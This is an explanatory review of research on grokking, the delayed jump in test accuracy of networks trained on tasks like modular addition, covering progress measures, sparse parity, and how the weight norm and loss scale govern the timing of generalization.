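# Complexity measures that track the onset of grokking

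## What is grokking, and what should a measure of its onset show?

Grokking is a delayed jump in a neural network's accuracy on unseen examples. The network first fits its training data almost perfectly while answering unseen examples no better than chance. After a long stretch of further training with no visible change, its accuracy on those examples climbs to nearly 100%. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers on the training data are.

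Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported and named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models, on half of all possible problems in division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The loss on those held-out problems rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, which a practitioner would normally take as a reason to stop training.

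Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They suggested that it may occur in any model whose search for a solution is guided by complexity as well as error. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it occurs in ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and showed that training settings can lengthen or remove the delay.

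Because test accuracy gives no information during the long flat stretch, researchers have looked for other quantities, computed from the weights, the internal activity or the loss, that change as the network moves from memorizing to generalizing.

### The standard experiment

Most of this work uses modular addition, which is addition on a clock with p hours. With p = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37. There are p² possible pairs (a, b). The experimenter picks a random fraction of them for training and keeps the rest for testing.

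DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) use a typical setup in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. With p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs, and for addition they train on 20% of them, or about 2,550. The network is a one-layer transformer that represents each symbol as a list of 128 numbers. They train it with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, using a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 (explained below). Chance accuracy is 1 in 113, or just under 1%. The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so it can learn their order, such as 57 coming after 56, only from the equations.

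Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the same prime and trained a network on 30% of the pairs for 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set. The network had memorized the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but its test accuracy approached 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. The final network computed sums through rotations around a circle.

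The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For one of their tasks, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25 to 30% of all problems, near the lower limit, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. Five such cuts would multiply that time by five to eight. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. With plentiful data, training and test accuracy rise almost together. The starting weights matter too. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) kept data, architecture and weight decay fixed and switched between grokking and ordinary steady learning by multiplying the initial weights by a constant. The long plateau is thus partly a product of settings that experimenters choose in order to see it.

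### Dating the two events

The *memorization time* is the first training step at which training accuracy crosses a fixed threshold, such as 0.99. The *grokking time* is the first step at which test accuracy crosses a fixed threshold, such as 0.9. The delay is the grokking time minus the memorization time.

Accuracy thresholds vary between papers. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) uses 0.99 for both training and test accuracy. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, uses 0.99 for training accuracy and 0.95 for test accuracy. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires a test accuracy of at least 0.98 at three consecutive evaluations, so that a momentary spike does not count. Manning-Coe and colleagues use "grokking time" for the delay itself, which they measure between the points where training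 and test accuracy each come within 5% of their maximum for the run.

For memorization these choices matter little. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, a definition based on the training loss gave a time within 20 steps of the accuracy-based one. The choices can matter more for grokking because test accuracy takes a while to rise, so a measure may change a few hundred steps before test accuracy reaches 0.99 but after it has passed 0.9. The interval between measurements also limits precision. Sivasankar saved the network every 100 steps, so smaller differences in timing can't be detected.

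Studies also differ on how long the delay must be, so the same run could count as grokking in one study and as ordinary learning in another. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) counts any positive delay, if it appears in all ten runs from different random starting points. Manning-Coe and colleagues require a delay longer than the time the network took to fit its training data. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), runs with a weight decay of 1 reached 99% test accuracy at step 3,398 on average, and runs with a weight decay of 2 at about step 1,528. The paper labels the faster group "early generalization", using a dividing line in the gap between the groups that was chosen after the data had been inspected.

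### Weight decay, singular values and entropy

*Weight decay* is a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. DeMoss and colleagues shrink weights by 0.1% per step, so a weight that received no other update would halve in about 700 steps. The rule favours solutions that reach a low loss with small weights. In the experiments of both DeMoss and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues, networks without weight decay or a similar constraint never generalized. Weight decay is not strictly required, however, since the network in Power and colleagues' million-step division run generalized without it.

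A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. Its *singular values* are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions. When a few are large and the rest are close to zero, the matrix acts almost entirely along a few directions, so far fewer numbers can describe it with little error.

*Entropy* measures how evenly a total is spread over its parts. For shares p₁, …, pₙ that add up to one, it is

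H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is zero when one part holds everything and log n when all parts are equal. With logarithms to base 2, the same formula gives the average number of bits needed to state an outcome drawn with those probabilities.

Dividing each singular value by the sum of all the singular values gives its share of the total. The exponential of the entropy of these shares, computed with natural logarithms, is the *effective rank*, a continuous count of the directions in use. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2.

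### Why complexity is a natural suspect

A network can fit the training pairs by storing the answers one by one, as a lookup table does, or by implementing the rule. Specifying one of 113 possible answers takes about 6.8 bits, so a table for 2,550 training pairs needs about 17,400 bits, and its size grows in proportion to the number of pairs. The rule, "add, then take the remainder after division by 113", has the same length however many training pairs there are.

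DeMoss and colleagues formalize this with the principle of minimum description length, under which the best model minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then the data given the model. A lookup table reduces the bits for the data to zero, but the table itself takes as many bits as the answers did, so the total is no smaller. A rule that produces the same answers can be stated in a small fraction of those bits.

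Statistical learning theory connects this to performance on new data through bounds of the general form

test error ≤ training error + a term that grows with model complexity.

Training error is practically zero both before and after the jump, so if such a bound explains the difference, the complexity term must have changed. This is a good reason to look at complexity, but it isn't proof. The bound only limits how high test error can be, and a network may do far better than that limit. DeMoss and colleagues computed the bound for their networks and found it too loose to guarantee anything, which they attribute to the large number of weights and the small dataset.

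The shortest possible description of a network cannot be computed in general, so researchers use other measures of complexity, which can disagree. For instance, weight decay keeps weights small, but DeMoss and colleagues point out that small weights can still hold a lot of detail in their finer digits. A network that seems simple when measured by the size of its weights may therefore still need many bits to store.

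### Leading, coincident and lagging measures

Suppose that someone tracks three quantities, A, B and C, through a single run. The run and its numbers are invented.

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 800 | Training accuracy crosses 0.99 (memorization time) |
| 6,000 | A drops |
| 9,500 | Test accuracy starts to rise from chance level |
| 9,800 | B drops |
| 10,000 | Test accuracy crosses 0.9 (grokking time) |
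| 14,000 | C drops |
| 20,000 | Training stops |

A is a *leading* measure because its characteristic change comes before test accuracy rises. B is *coincident* because it changes during the rise, and C is *lagging* because it changes afterward. If the drop in A triggers an alarm, the *lead time* is the number of steps from the alarm to the grokking time, which is 4,000 here. B also has a lead time of 200 steps by this definition, even though test accuracy is already rising when B drops. A very short lead time therefore may not mean that a measure changed before test accuracy began to rise.

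A very long lead can also be misleading. Suppose that a fourth quantity, D, drops at step 700, as the network finishes fitting its training data. Its lead is 9,300 steps, the longest of all, but the drop may have nothing to do with generalization. Sivasankar encountered this problem with a measure that records how many internal units have settled on the same component of the task's mathematical structure. The measure often changed before grokking, but memorization also came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and on average by a wider margin. In an earlier version of the preprint, Sivasankar treated the measure's lead as evidence that it had detected the generalizing mechanism. He has since withdrawn that version's causal and predictive claims.

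### Whether, when, and what the network has learned

A measure of onset can serve different purposes, and success at one does not carry over to the others.

Predicting *whether* a run will grok means separating runs that will generalize from runs that will not, even when they differ only in their random seed. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), three out of five eight-layer networks trained with the same settings but different seeds grokked, after a mean delay of about 33,000 steps. The other two had not grokked when training stopped at step 400,000. A useful predictor should not give an alarm on runs like these two, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of such runs on which it does. The label "never grokked" needs some caution, because a two-layer network in the same experiments generalized as late as step 212,000 and would have received that label if training had stopped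 earlier.

Predicting *when* is a different problem. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model simple enough to show why. It classifies points with the help of one reliable feature of small strength ε, among many noise features that happen to fit part of the training labels. During training the contribution of the reliable feature approaches

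θ* = 1 − λ/(εq),

or zero if this is negative. Here λ is the amount of weight decay and q, between 0 and 1, is the part of the training labels that the noise features cannot reproduce. The approach takes a time of order 1/(εq). Whether the model generalizes depends on where it ends up, and too much weight decay leaves θ* too low for the required accuracy. When it generalizes depends on speed. Without weight decay the end point is 1 for any positive ε and q, and a weaker signal only lengthens the wait. For real networks no comparable formula was available to Nanda and colleagues, who wrote that they lacked a general notion of criticality from which to predict the moment of transition.

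*Describing the solution afterwards* is a third use, and it requires waiting until the measure settles. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026), a single-author preprint, tracked the effective rank of the embedding, the matrix that turns input symbols into lists of numbers. On modular arithmetic, the rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after the network had generalized. In simple feed-forward networks, its value at the grokking time overestimated the final value by a factor of three to five. A measure that lags like this can't warn of grokking, but it may well be the right one for comparing finished networks.

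Papers often support a measure with a plot in which it moves together with test accuracy, or with a correlation between the two, but neither settles any of these matters. If we treat test accuracy, A and C in the invented run above as switches that each flip once, at steps 10,000, 6,000 and 14,000 respectively, then A and C correlate equally strongly with test accuracy over the 20,000 steps, at about 0.65. Yet A flips 4,000 steps before test accuracy, while C flips 4,000 steps after it.

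Comparing many runs does not solve this problem. If the runs that generalize have weight decay and the others do not, any quantity that responds to weight decay will separate the two groups, even if it is unrelated to generalization. Test accuracy also stops varying once it reaches its ceiling, so a correlation with it carries no information about how the solution continues to change.

Correlating a measure's timing with the grokking time across runs is a better test, but it can still mislead. Sivasankar's measure came before grokking in most runs, but across runs its timing was only weakly related to the grokking time, with a rank correlation of 0.18 (1 would mean that both put the runs in the same order). *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), another single-author preprint, reports the reverse, a strong correlation with little warning, in small language models rather than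 a grokking task. Howe trained 30 networks with identical settings, and each learned to continue repeated text between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, put the networks in almost exactly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.977, but its median warning was 50 steps. A signal from inside the network achieved the same correlation with a median warning of 975 steps.

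## Is there measurable progress before test accuracy rises?

A flat test curve has at least two possible explanations. Beren Millidge suggested in 2022 that training may move the weights at random among settings that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalizes. Alternatively, the network may build the general solution gradually, while test accuracy is too coarse to show it. Only the second explanation leaves any progress to measure before test accuracy rises.

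A *progress measure* is a quantity that changes steadily as the network approaches generalization, while test accuracy is still flat. The clearest examples come from tasks where researchers already know what the fully trained network computes.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds modulo 113. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is a *frequency*: as a runs from 0 to 112, the angle goes k times around the circle. Standard trigonometric identities turn the sines and cosines for a and b into those for a + b. The network then gives every candidate answer c a score, called a *logit*, that grows with

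cos(w(a + b − c)).

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct answer. For 100 + 50, the answer 37 leaves 150 − 37 = 113, which makes the angle exactly k full turns. But a single frequency separates the answers poorly, because at any frequency some wrong answer gets a cosine of 0.998. The network therefore adds up the cosines for several frequencies, which are all close to 1 only for the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies, which they call the *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the answer 37 gets a total of 5 and its neighbour 38 gets about −2.

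This account was tested by deleting parts of the finished network's logits. Deleting any one key frequency raised the loss considerably. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the other parts had been slightly harmful.

### Restricted and excluded loss

The same deletions can be applied to earlier versions of the network, saved during training. Any table of logits for all pairs (a, b) can be written as a sum of waves in a and b. This gives two measures:

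- *Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting every wave except those of the key frequencies and a constant term. It is low once the Fourier solution works on its own.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low while the network can fit its training pairs without the Fourier solution.

Excluded loss relies on Nanda and colleagues' assumption that a memorizing solution would spread over all frequencies, so removing five of them would hardly affect it but would ruin the Fourier solution.

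They divide the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During memorization, excluded loss falls together with the ordinary training loss, so the network is fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies.

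During circuit formation, the training loss stays flat but excluded loss rises. The network answers the training pairs as well as before but depends increasingly on the key frequencies to do so. A *circuit* is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Here, the Fourier circuit gradually takes over from the memorizing one, but the ordinary loss curves don't show this change for 8,000 epochs.

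In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes what is left of the memorizing circuit, because the Fourier circuit fits the same training data with smaller weights. Test loss drops only in this phase, after the general mechanism has formed. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, also changes sharply as the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. In this run it changes at the same time as test loss, although using it this way too requires knowing the Fourier solution.

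A network can form the Fourier circuit before it answers unseen pairs correctly because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest logit. On an unseen pair, the Fourier circuit's contribution can grow for a long time without changing the accuracy, as long as the memorizing circuit adds more to the logits of wrong answers. In *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) separately estimate how much each circuit adds to the logit of the correct answer, under the hypothesis that only these two families of circuits affect the loss in modular addition.

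Nanda and colleagues reported similar results for other network sizes, primes and amounts of training data. The run is good evidence of progress during the plateau, but neither loss can be used to predict when test accuracy will jump. Excluded loss starts to rise as soon as memorization ends, about 8,000 epochs before the jump, and the point where it starts rising can't be used to tell how long the plateau will last. Restricted loss also starts to fall before test loss does, but its curve bends when grokking begins, so part of its change coincides with grokking.

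### Hidden progress on sparse parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task where mathematics can explain why accuracy rises abruptly even though progress is gradual. The input is a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the numbers at a hidden set S of k positions. For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets.

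The task is hard because partly correct guesses are no more accurate than chance. For example, a learner who multiplies the entries at two correct positions and one wrong one matches the label exactly half the time.

Many kinds of networks nevertheless learned the task, usually after a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error. None succeeded early in a million trials, whereas a blind search would sometimes have done so by luck. Runs with the same starting weights also finished at similar times even when they saw different examples, so the waiting time depended mostly on those weights.

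The explanation begins with the gradient, which tells the training procedure how to adjust each weight. Take a single neuron that is active when the sum of the entries is zero or more, and let f be 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise. With the simple loss that Barak and colleagues use for this example, the first adjustment to the weight on position i is proportional to the average of

f × label × xᵢ

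over all inputs. If i belongs to S, then xᵢ is already a factor of the label. Since xᵢ² = 1, it cancels, and a product of k − 1 entries remains. If i does not belong to S, the product has k + 1 entries.

The *Fourier gap* compares how strongly f correlates with these two kinds of products. Write f̂(T) for the average of f times the product of the entries in a set T. The function f has a Fourier gap of γ at S if

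|f̂(S⁻)| ≥ |f̂(S⁺)| + γ

for every set S⁻ made by removing one position from S and every set S⁺ made by adding one. When γ is positive, the relevant weights get larger adjustments than the irrelevant ones.

With five entries, two of them relevant, the averages are 3/16 for the relevant positions and −1/16 for the other three, so the gap is 1/8. The first step therefore raises the relevant weights and slightly lowers the others, although the network still can't compute the label. For strings of length n with k relevant positions, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k − 1)/2), so training on longer strings needs many examples to tell the relevant positions from the noise.

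A second, idealized network shows why accuracy stays flat in the meantime. It divides the input into k blocks, each with one relevant position, computes a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the sums. Each relevant weight then grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With k = 3 and three equal weights of size w, this means

dw/dt = w².

Starting from w = 1, the solution is w = 1/(1 − t). The weight doubles by t = 0.5 and reaches ten times its starting value by t = 0.9, growing increasingly fast. The irrelevant weights do not change on average, but for most of this time their combined noise exceeds the contribution of the relevant ones. Barak and colleagues proved that for k of 3 or more, the share of training time that this network spends with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

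In ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since the start of training increased gradually during the plateau. It behaved differently when the networks were trained on noise instead of a real parity. The Fourier gap also tended to grow during training, which the paper's theory does not explain.

These results apply to grokking only indirectly. In the main experiments the network saw fresh examples at every step, so it had nothing to memorize. Barak and colleagues did observe grokking when they trained repeatedly on a small fixed sample with weight decay, but they present those runs as preliminary. Their work therefore shows that a network can improve while its curve is flat, but the direct evidence of hidden progress after memorization comes from networks like the one Nanda and colleagues studied.

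### Do the neurons synchronize before grokking?

Restricted and excluded loss use key frequencies taken from the finished network. Sivasankar's measure, which he calls the Frequency Synchronization Degree, does not need them. For each neuron in one layer, it averages the neuron's activity over all pairs with the same sum and finds the frequency that best describes how this average varies. If s is the share of neurons that have the most common frequency, the measure is

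(s − c)/(1 − c),

where c is the share expected by chance, one divided by the number of frequencies. It equals 1 when all neurons share a frequency. For p = 97 there are 48 frequencies, so if 60% of the neurons agree, the measure is about 0.59.

In the first version of the preprint *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, the measure reached 0.8 before grokking in all nine runs on modular addition. It did so 500 to 3,000 steps earlier, with a mean of 1,722. Truong cited this result in July 2026 to contrast it with the rank of the embedding, which fell after grokking.

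Sivasankar no longer relies on these figures. The paper's current version omits the addition experiments they come from, and Sivasankar has not re-examined those experiments with the corrected procedures. Some of the original numbers were inconsistent. For one run, the first version puts synchronization at step 1,500 in one table and step 2,500 in another, so the lead is either 2,500 or 1,500 steps. Two of the nine leads were also only 500 steps, the interval between saved networks.

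The original significance test could not have failed, because it shuffled the frequencies among the neurons and recomputed the measure. Shuffling does not change how many neurons have each frequency, so the result was always the same. The current version compares trained networks with untrained ones. The claim that synchronization causes grokking relied on an experiment in which raising weight decay after the neurons had synchronized led to earlier grokking. This tests the effect of weight decay, because the experiment did not alter synchronization.

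The most instructive correction concerns modular multiplication. In the first version, the neurons appeared to synchronize 10,000 steps after grokking, so Sivasankar concluded that the early signal was specific to addition. But the analysis had averaged activity over pairs with the same sum rather than the same product.

Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition of exponents if each non-zero number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, or 5. Frequencies that are simple in this ordering look scrambled when the numbers are in their usual order.

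Sivasankar therefore repeated the analysis on 60 multiplication runs, 20 for each of three primes, and grouped pairs by their product. He analyzed the same activity in both orderings and required the score in each to stay the same amount above the level of untrained networks for 500 steps. With a middle value for that amount, synchronization appeared earlier in the exponent ordering in 57 runs, later in two, and at the same time in one. The timing of the signal thus depends heavily on whether the researcher looks for the right structure. In the wrong ordering, even a layer organized entirely around one frequency scores only about 0.35 to 0.40, so it would never reach a threshold of 0.5.

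This comparison does not restore the claim of early warning, because it only shows that one reading detects structure sooner than another.

### The need to know the algorithm

All these measures depend on knowing something about the solution, to different degrees. Restricted and excluded loss require both the Fourier algorithm and the key frequencies of the finished network, so nobody could have plotted them while the original run was still on its plateau. Sivasankar's measure doesn't require a finished network, but the researcher has to choose the right ordering of the answers. To compute the Fourier gap for parity, one has to know the hidden set S, which is what the network is supposed to find. The largest weight change can be computed without such knowledge, but interpreting it as progress relies on an analysis of this particular task.

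Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand how a one-layer network performs a single task, and they point out that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder problems. They therefore called for progress measures that do not depend on the task. Howe's early signal in small language models shows that internal warnings are possible outside arithmetic, but for most abilities no one knows which circuit to track.

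General complexity measures, such as the size of the weights, their effective rank or their compressed length, might track progress before test accuracy rises. A researcher can compute them without knowing what the network has learned. But they may fall for reasons other than the formation of a general solution, whereas a fall in restricted loss shows directly that the Fourier solution is improving.

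## Does the weight norm signal the transition?

The *weight norm* is the simplest general measure of complexity. For a network with weights w₁, …, wₙ, it is

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

Two weights of 3 and 4 give a norm of 5, and doubling every weight doubles the norm. Researchers can compute the norm at any training step without test data.

In many grokking runs, the weight norm rises and then falls. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) tracked it in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo p = 113 with a weight decay of 1. The norm peaked while the network fitted its training data but failed on the test data, then dropped below its starting value as the network generalized. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to how the network represents numbers. If the representation is arbitrary, the later layers need large weights to handle roughly p² pairs separately, whereas a representation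 that reflects the order of the numbers leaves them only about p cases.

The norm does not always rise at first. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, it fell rapidly from the start in all six configurations, and each network grokked when its norm was near its lowest point.

### A band of norms that generalize

Liu and colleagues claim that solutions that generalize have weight norms in a band around some value w_c. To find the band, they trained networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights to the chosen norm after every step. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high below w_c and close to zero above it. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near w_c. Many solutions with norms above w_c therefore fit the training data but fail on new data.

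A network that starts above w_c quickly reaches one of these solutions. The training loss then has almost no slope, so only weight decay still moves the weights, and it shrinks them towards the band. With a learning rate η, a weight decay λ and a starting norm w₀, this takes about

ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

steps. At DeMoss and colleagues' settings, halving the norm takes the 700 steps mentioned earlier.

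This formula cannot be the whole explanation. Weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights about 3,000-fold during the 8,000-step plateau in Nanda and colleagues' main run, which used the same settings. Liu and colleagues' fuller model has a second stage, in which the training loss counteracts weight decay and the norm no longer falls freely. The network then drifts slowly along the edge of the low-loss region while its representation improves. Both stages take a time proportional to 1/(ηλ).

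The experiments support this dependence on weight decay. In the transformer, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude, although some random seeds consistently took longer than others. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a related result, that when the weight decay λ is very small, training first reaches a set of solutions that fit the data, then drifts along that set towards smaller norms on a timescale of 1/λ. The result concerns the training loss, so it does not guarantee that a solution with a smaller norm will generalize.

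Liu and colleagues also held the transformer's norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value throughout training. Training and test accuracy then rose together, and grokking almost disappeared.

### What happens when the norm cannot fall

A falling norm may help a network generalize, or it may result from generalization. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that a network might find the general solution first, and that weight decay can then shrink the weights without harming accuracy.

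Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this in the preprint *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by fixing the norm at different levels. They first used ordinary training to teach a two-layer network without attention addition modulo 59. As the training set grew from 30% to 65% of all pairs, the norm at the grokking time stayed between 54.8 and 56.4, with a typical variation of 1 to 2%. At a weight decay of 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate left this norm at about 49, even though the grokking time changed sevenfold.

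This value fell as weight decay increased, from about 63 with a weight decay of 0.3 to 55 with 1 and 49 with 3. It grew with the size of the task, from 42 for p = 29 to 67 for p = 97. A researcher could therefore use it as a threshold only after calibrating it on similar runs.

In the main experiment, Truong and colleagues multiplied all weights by a common factor after every step to hold the weight norm at ρ times the value it normally has at grokking. They gave each condition the same starting weights and training data, and ran 16 seeds.

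| ρ | Norm | Median grokking time, learning rate 0.001 | Median grokking time, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network grokked at every norm level, so grokking does not require one particular norm. But a higher norm delayed grokking considerably. At a learning rate of 0.001, none of the runs with ρ = 1.30 grokked before step 20,000. Truong and colleagues had earlier stopped such runs at that point and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

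Between ρ = 0.85 and ρ = 1.15, the grokking time is proportional to

e^(αρ), with α about 7.5.

Raising the norm by 10% adds 0.1 to ρ and multiplies the time by e^0.75, or about 2.1, which would delay grokking from step 4,000 to about step 8,500. A finer sweep of ten levels extended the exponential range to ρ = 1.25. Truong and colleagues found similar exponents, from 7.07 to 7.92, for four primes between 41 and 71. For p = 31, the network held at ρ = 0.85 memorized its training data but did not grok in the time available, so the norm can apparently also be too low.

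The paper's headline figure, that the norm changes the grokking time about 19-fold, compares ρ = 0.85 with ρ = 1.30. The delay grows exponentially from ρ = 0.85 to 1.15, by a measured factor of 9, and more slowly above that range. If the exponential growth continued to ρ = 1.30, the total factor would be about 29. The 19-fold figure may be slightly low, because a few runs at ρ = 1.30 had not grokked when training stopped at step 30,000.

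Truong and colleagues contrast this with a roughly twofold effect of the learning rate, but that comparison depends on the norm. At ρ = 1, raising the learning rate eightfold cut the grokking time to less than a third.

Lyle and colleagues argue that grokking depends on the *effective learning rate*, the size of an update relative to the size of the weights, and they triggered grokking at chosen moments by raising it. But in the clamp experiment, a 15% higher norm more than tripled the grokking time while lowering the effective learning rate by only 13%. An eightfold change in the learning rate had an effect of about the same size, so the effective learning rate cannot account for most of the delay in this network.

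Weight decay is harder to separate from the norm. Truong and colleagues accept that holding the norm low has the same effect as stronger weight decay. They argue that holding it high is different, because no weight decay setting leads to grokking at norms of 63 to 71. But that comparison covered only weight decays from 1 to 8. Their unconstrained runs with a weight decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, nearly the same as the norm at ρ = 1.15. Ordinary training can therefore reach at least part of the high-norm range.

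### Why a single rescaling has little effect

When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights only once and then let training continue, the grokking time stayed within about 15% of normal for ρ from 0.70 to 1.30. When they held the norm fixed instead, the time changed by a factor of 7.3 over a narrower range of ρ, from 0.90 to 1.15. After a single rescaling, the gradient and weight decay soon bring the norm back to its usual path, so the network spends little time at the altered norm.

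Small starting weights had no lasting effect for the same reason. This seems to conflict with the experiments of Manning-Coe and colleagues, where the scale of the starting weights determined whether a network grokked. The difference is probably due to their weight decay of 0.00003 instead of 1, which let the initial scale persist for much longer.

### The scale of the outputs

The weight norm may matter only because larger weights usually produce larger logits (the model's scores for each answer). *Cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classification, converts the logits into probabilities. Once the correct answer's logit far exceeds the others, its probability is close to 1 and the loss is almost flat, so very little gradient is left to improve the solution.

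In a follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) separated the weight norm from the scale of the logits by adding a *temperature*, a fixed number that divides the logits before they enter the loss. Since the temperature is not a weight, it can change the scale of the logits while the norm stays the same.

For p = 59, raising the norm by 15% increased the grokking time from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Using a temperature to restore the logits to their original scale, with the norm still raised, cut the grokking time to about 5,200 steps, removing 83% of the increase. For p = 97, it removed 89%. The memorization time stayed close to 200 steps, so the temperature did not simply speed up all learning.

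*Mean-squared error* is a loss that pulls each output towards a fixed target value, so with it the temperature could hardly change the scale of the outputs. Raising the norm by 15% still lengthened the grokking time, but by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 instead of 3.4. Truong does not claim to know how the norm acts in that case.

Normalization also weakens the link between norm and outputs. *LayerNorm*, a standard component of transformers, rescales the network's internal activity to a fixed size, so doubling a matrix that feeds directly into it leaves the result practically unchanged. In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17% across training fractions, while the norm of the *unembedding*, the matrix that produces the logits after the last LayerNorm, varied by only 3 to 5%. Holding the norm of any one group of weights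 above its usual value delayed grokking by at most a factor of two.

Without LayerNorm, the exponential law reappeared and was steeper, with α about 15, so grokking takes almost five times as long when the norm is 10% larger. The median grokking time rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 6,608 at ρ = 1 and 73,966 at ρ = 1.15.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that the norm can control the timing of grokking. But the two preprints share a lead author and mostly use the same small network, so the follow-up is not an independent replication.

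### Grokking while the norm grows

Networks can grok while their weight norm rises, so a falling norm is not necessary for grokking. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, and the networks grokked even though the norm rose continuously. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), Kumar and colleagues had already seen the norm increase during the transition in modular addition in 2023, and Golechha later reported similar behaviour on images of handwritten digits.

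Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, offer an explanation. Their paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Weight decay acts as a penalty on the ordinary weight norm, but training can penalize other quantities instead:

- The *ℓ1 norm* is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Penalizing it favours *sparse* solutions, in which many weights are zero.
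- The *nuclear norm* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Penalizing it favours *low-rank* solutions, which use few directions.

Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the loss and for small enough settings, training with such a penalty has two phases. The network first fits the training data while staying near its starting point. The penalty then slowly moves it towards a solution where the penalized quantity is small. With a learning rate η and a penalty strength β, this second phase takes a number of steps proportional to

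1/(ηβ).

If training reaches a solution that also generalizes, the result is grokking. Halving either the learning rate or the penalty doubles the time it takes to reach that solution. Liu and colleagues found the same dependence for weight decay.

The theorem leaves open what happens to the ordinary norm in the meantime. Suppose that the correct values of two weights are (0, 1), and that the only training example requires

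x + 2y = 2.

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. The pair with the smallest ordinary norm, (0.4, 0.8), is wrong. Its norm is about 0.89, while the correct pair, (0, 1), has a norm of 1. The correct pair has the smallest ℓ1 norm of any solution, at 1, compared with 1.2 for the wrong pair. If training moves from the wrong pair to the correct one, the ℓ1 norm falls and the ordinary norm rises as the model becomes correct.

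Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem. The model had to recover 100 numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 measurements. With a small ℓ1 penalty, it soon matched the measurements but recovered the numbers only much later. In a second task, the model had to fill in a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 2 from 70 of its entries. With a nuclear-norm penalty, the unneeded singular values shrank to zero one after another, from the smallest up, and the model then recovered the missing entries.

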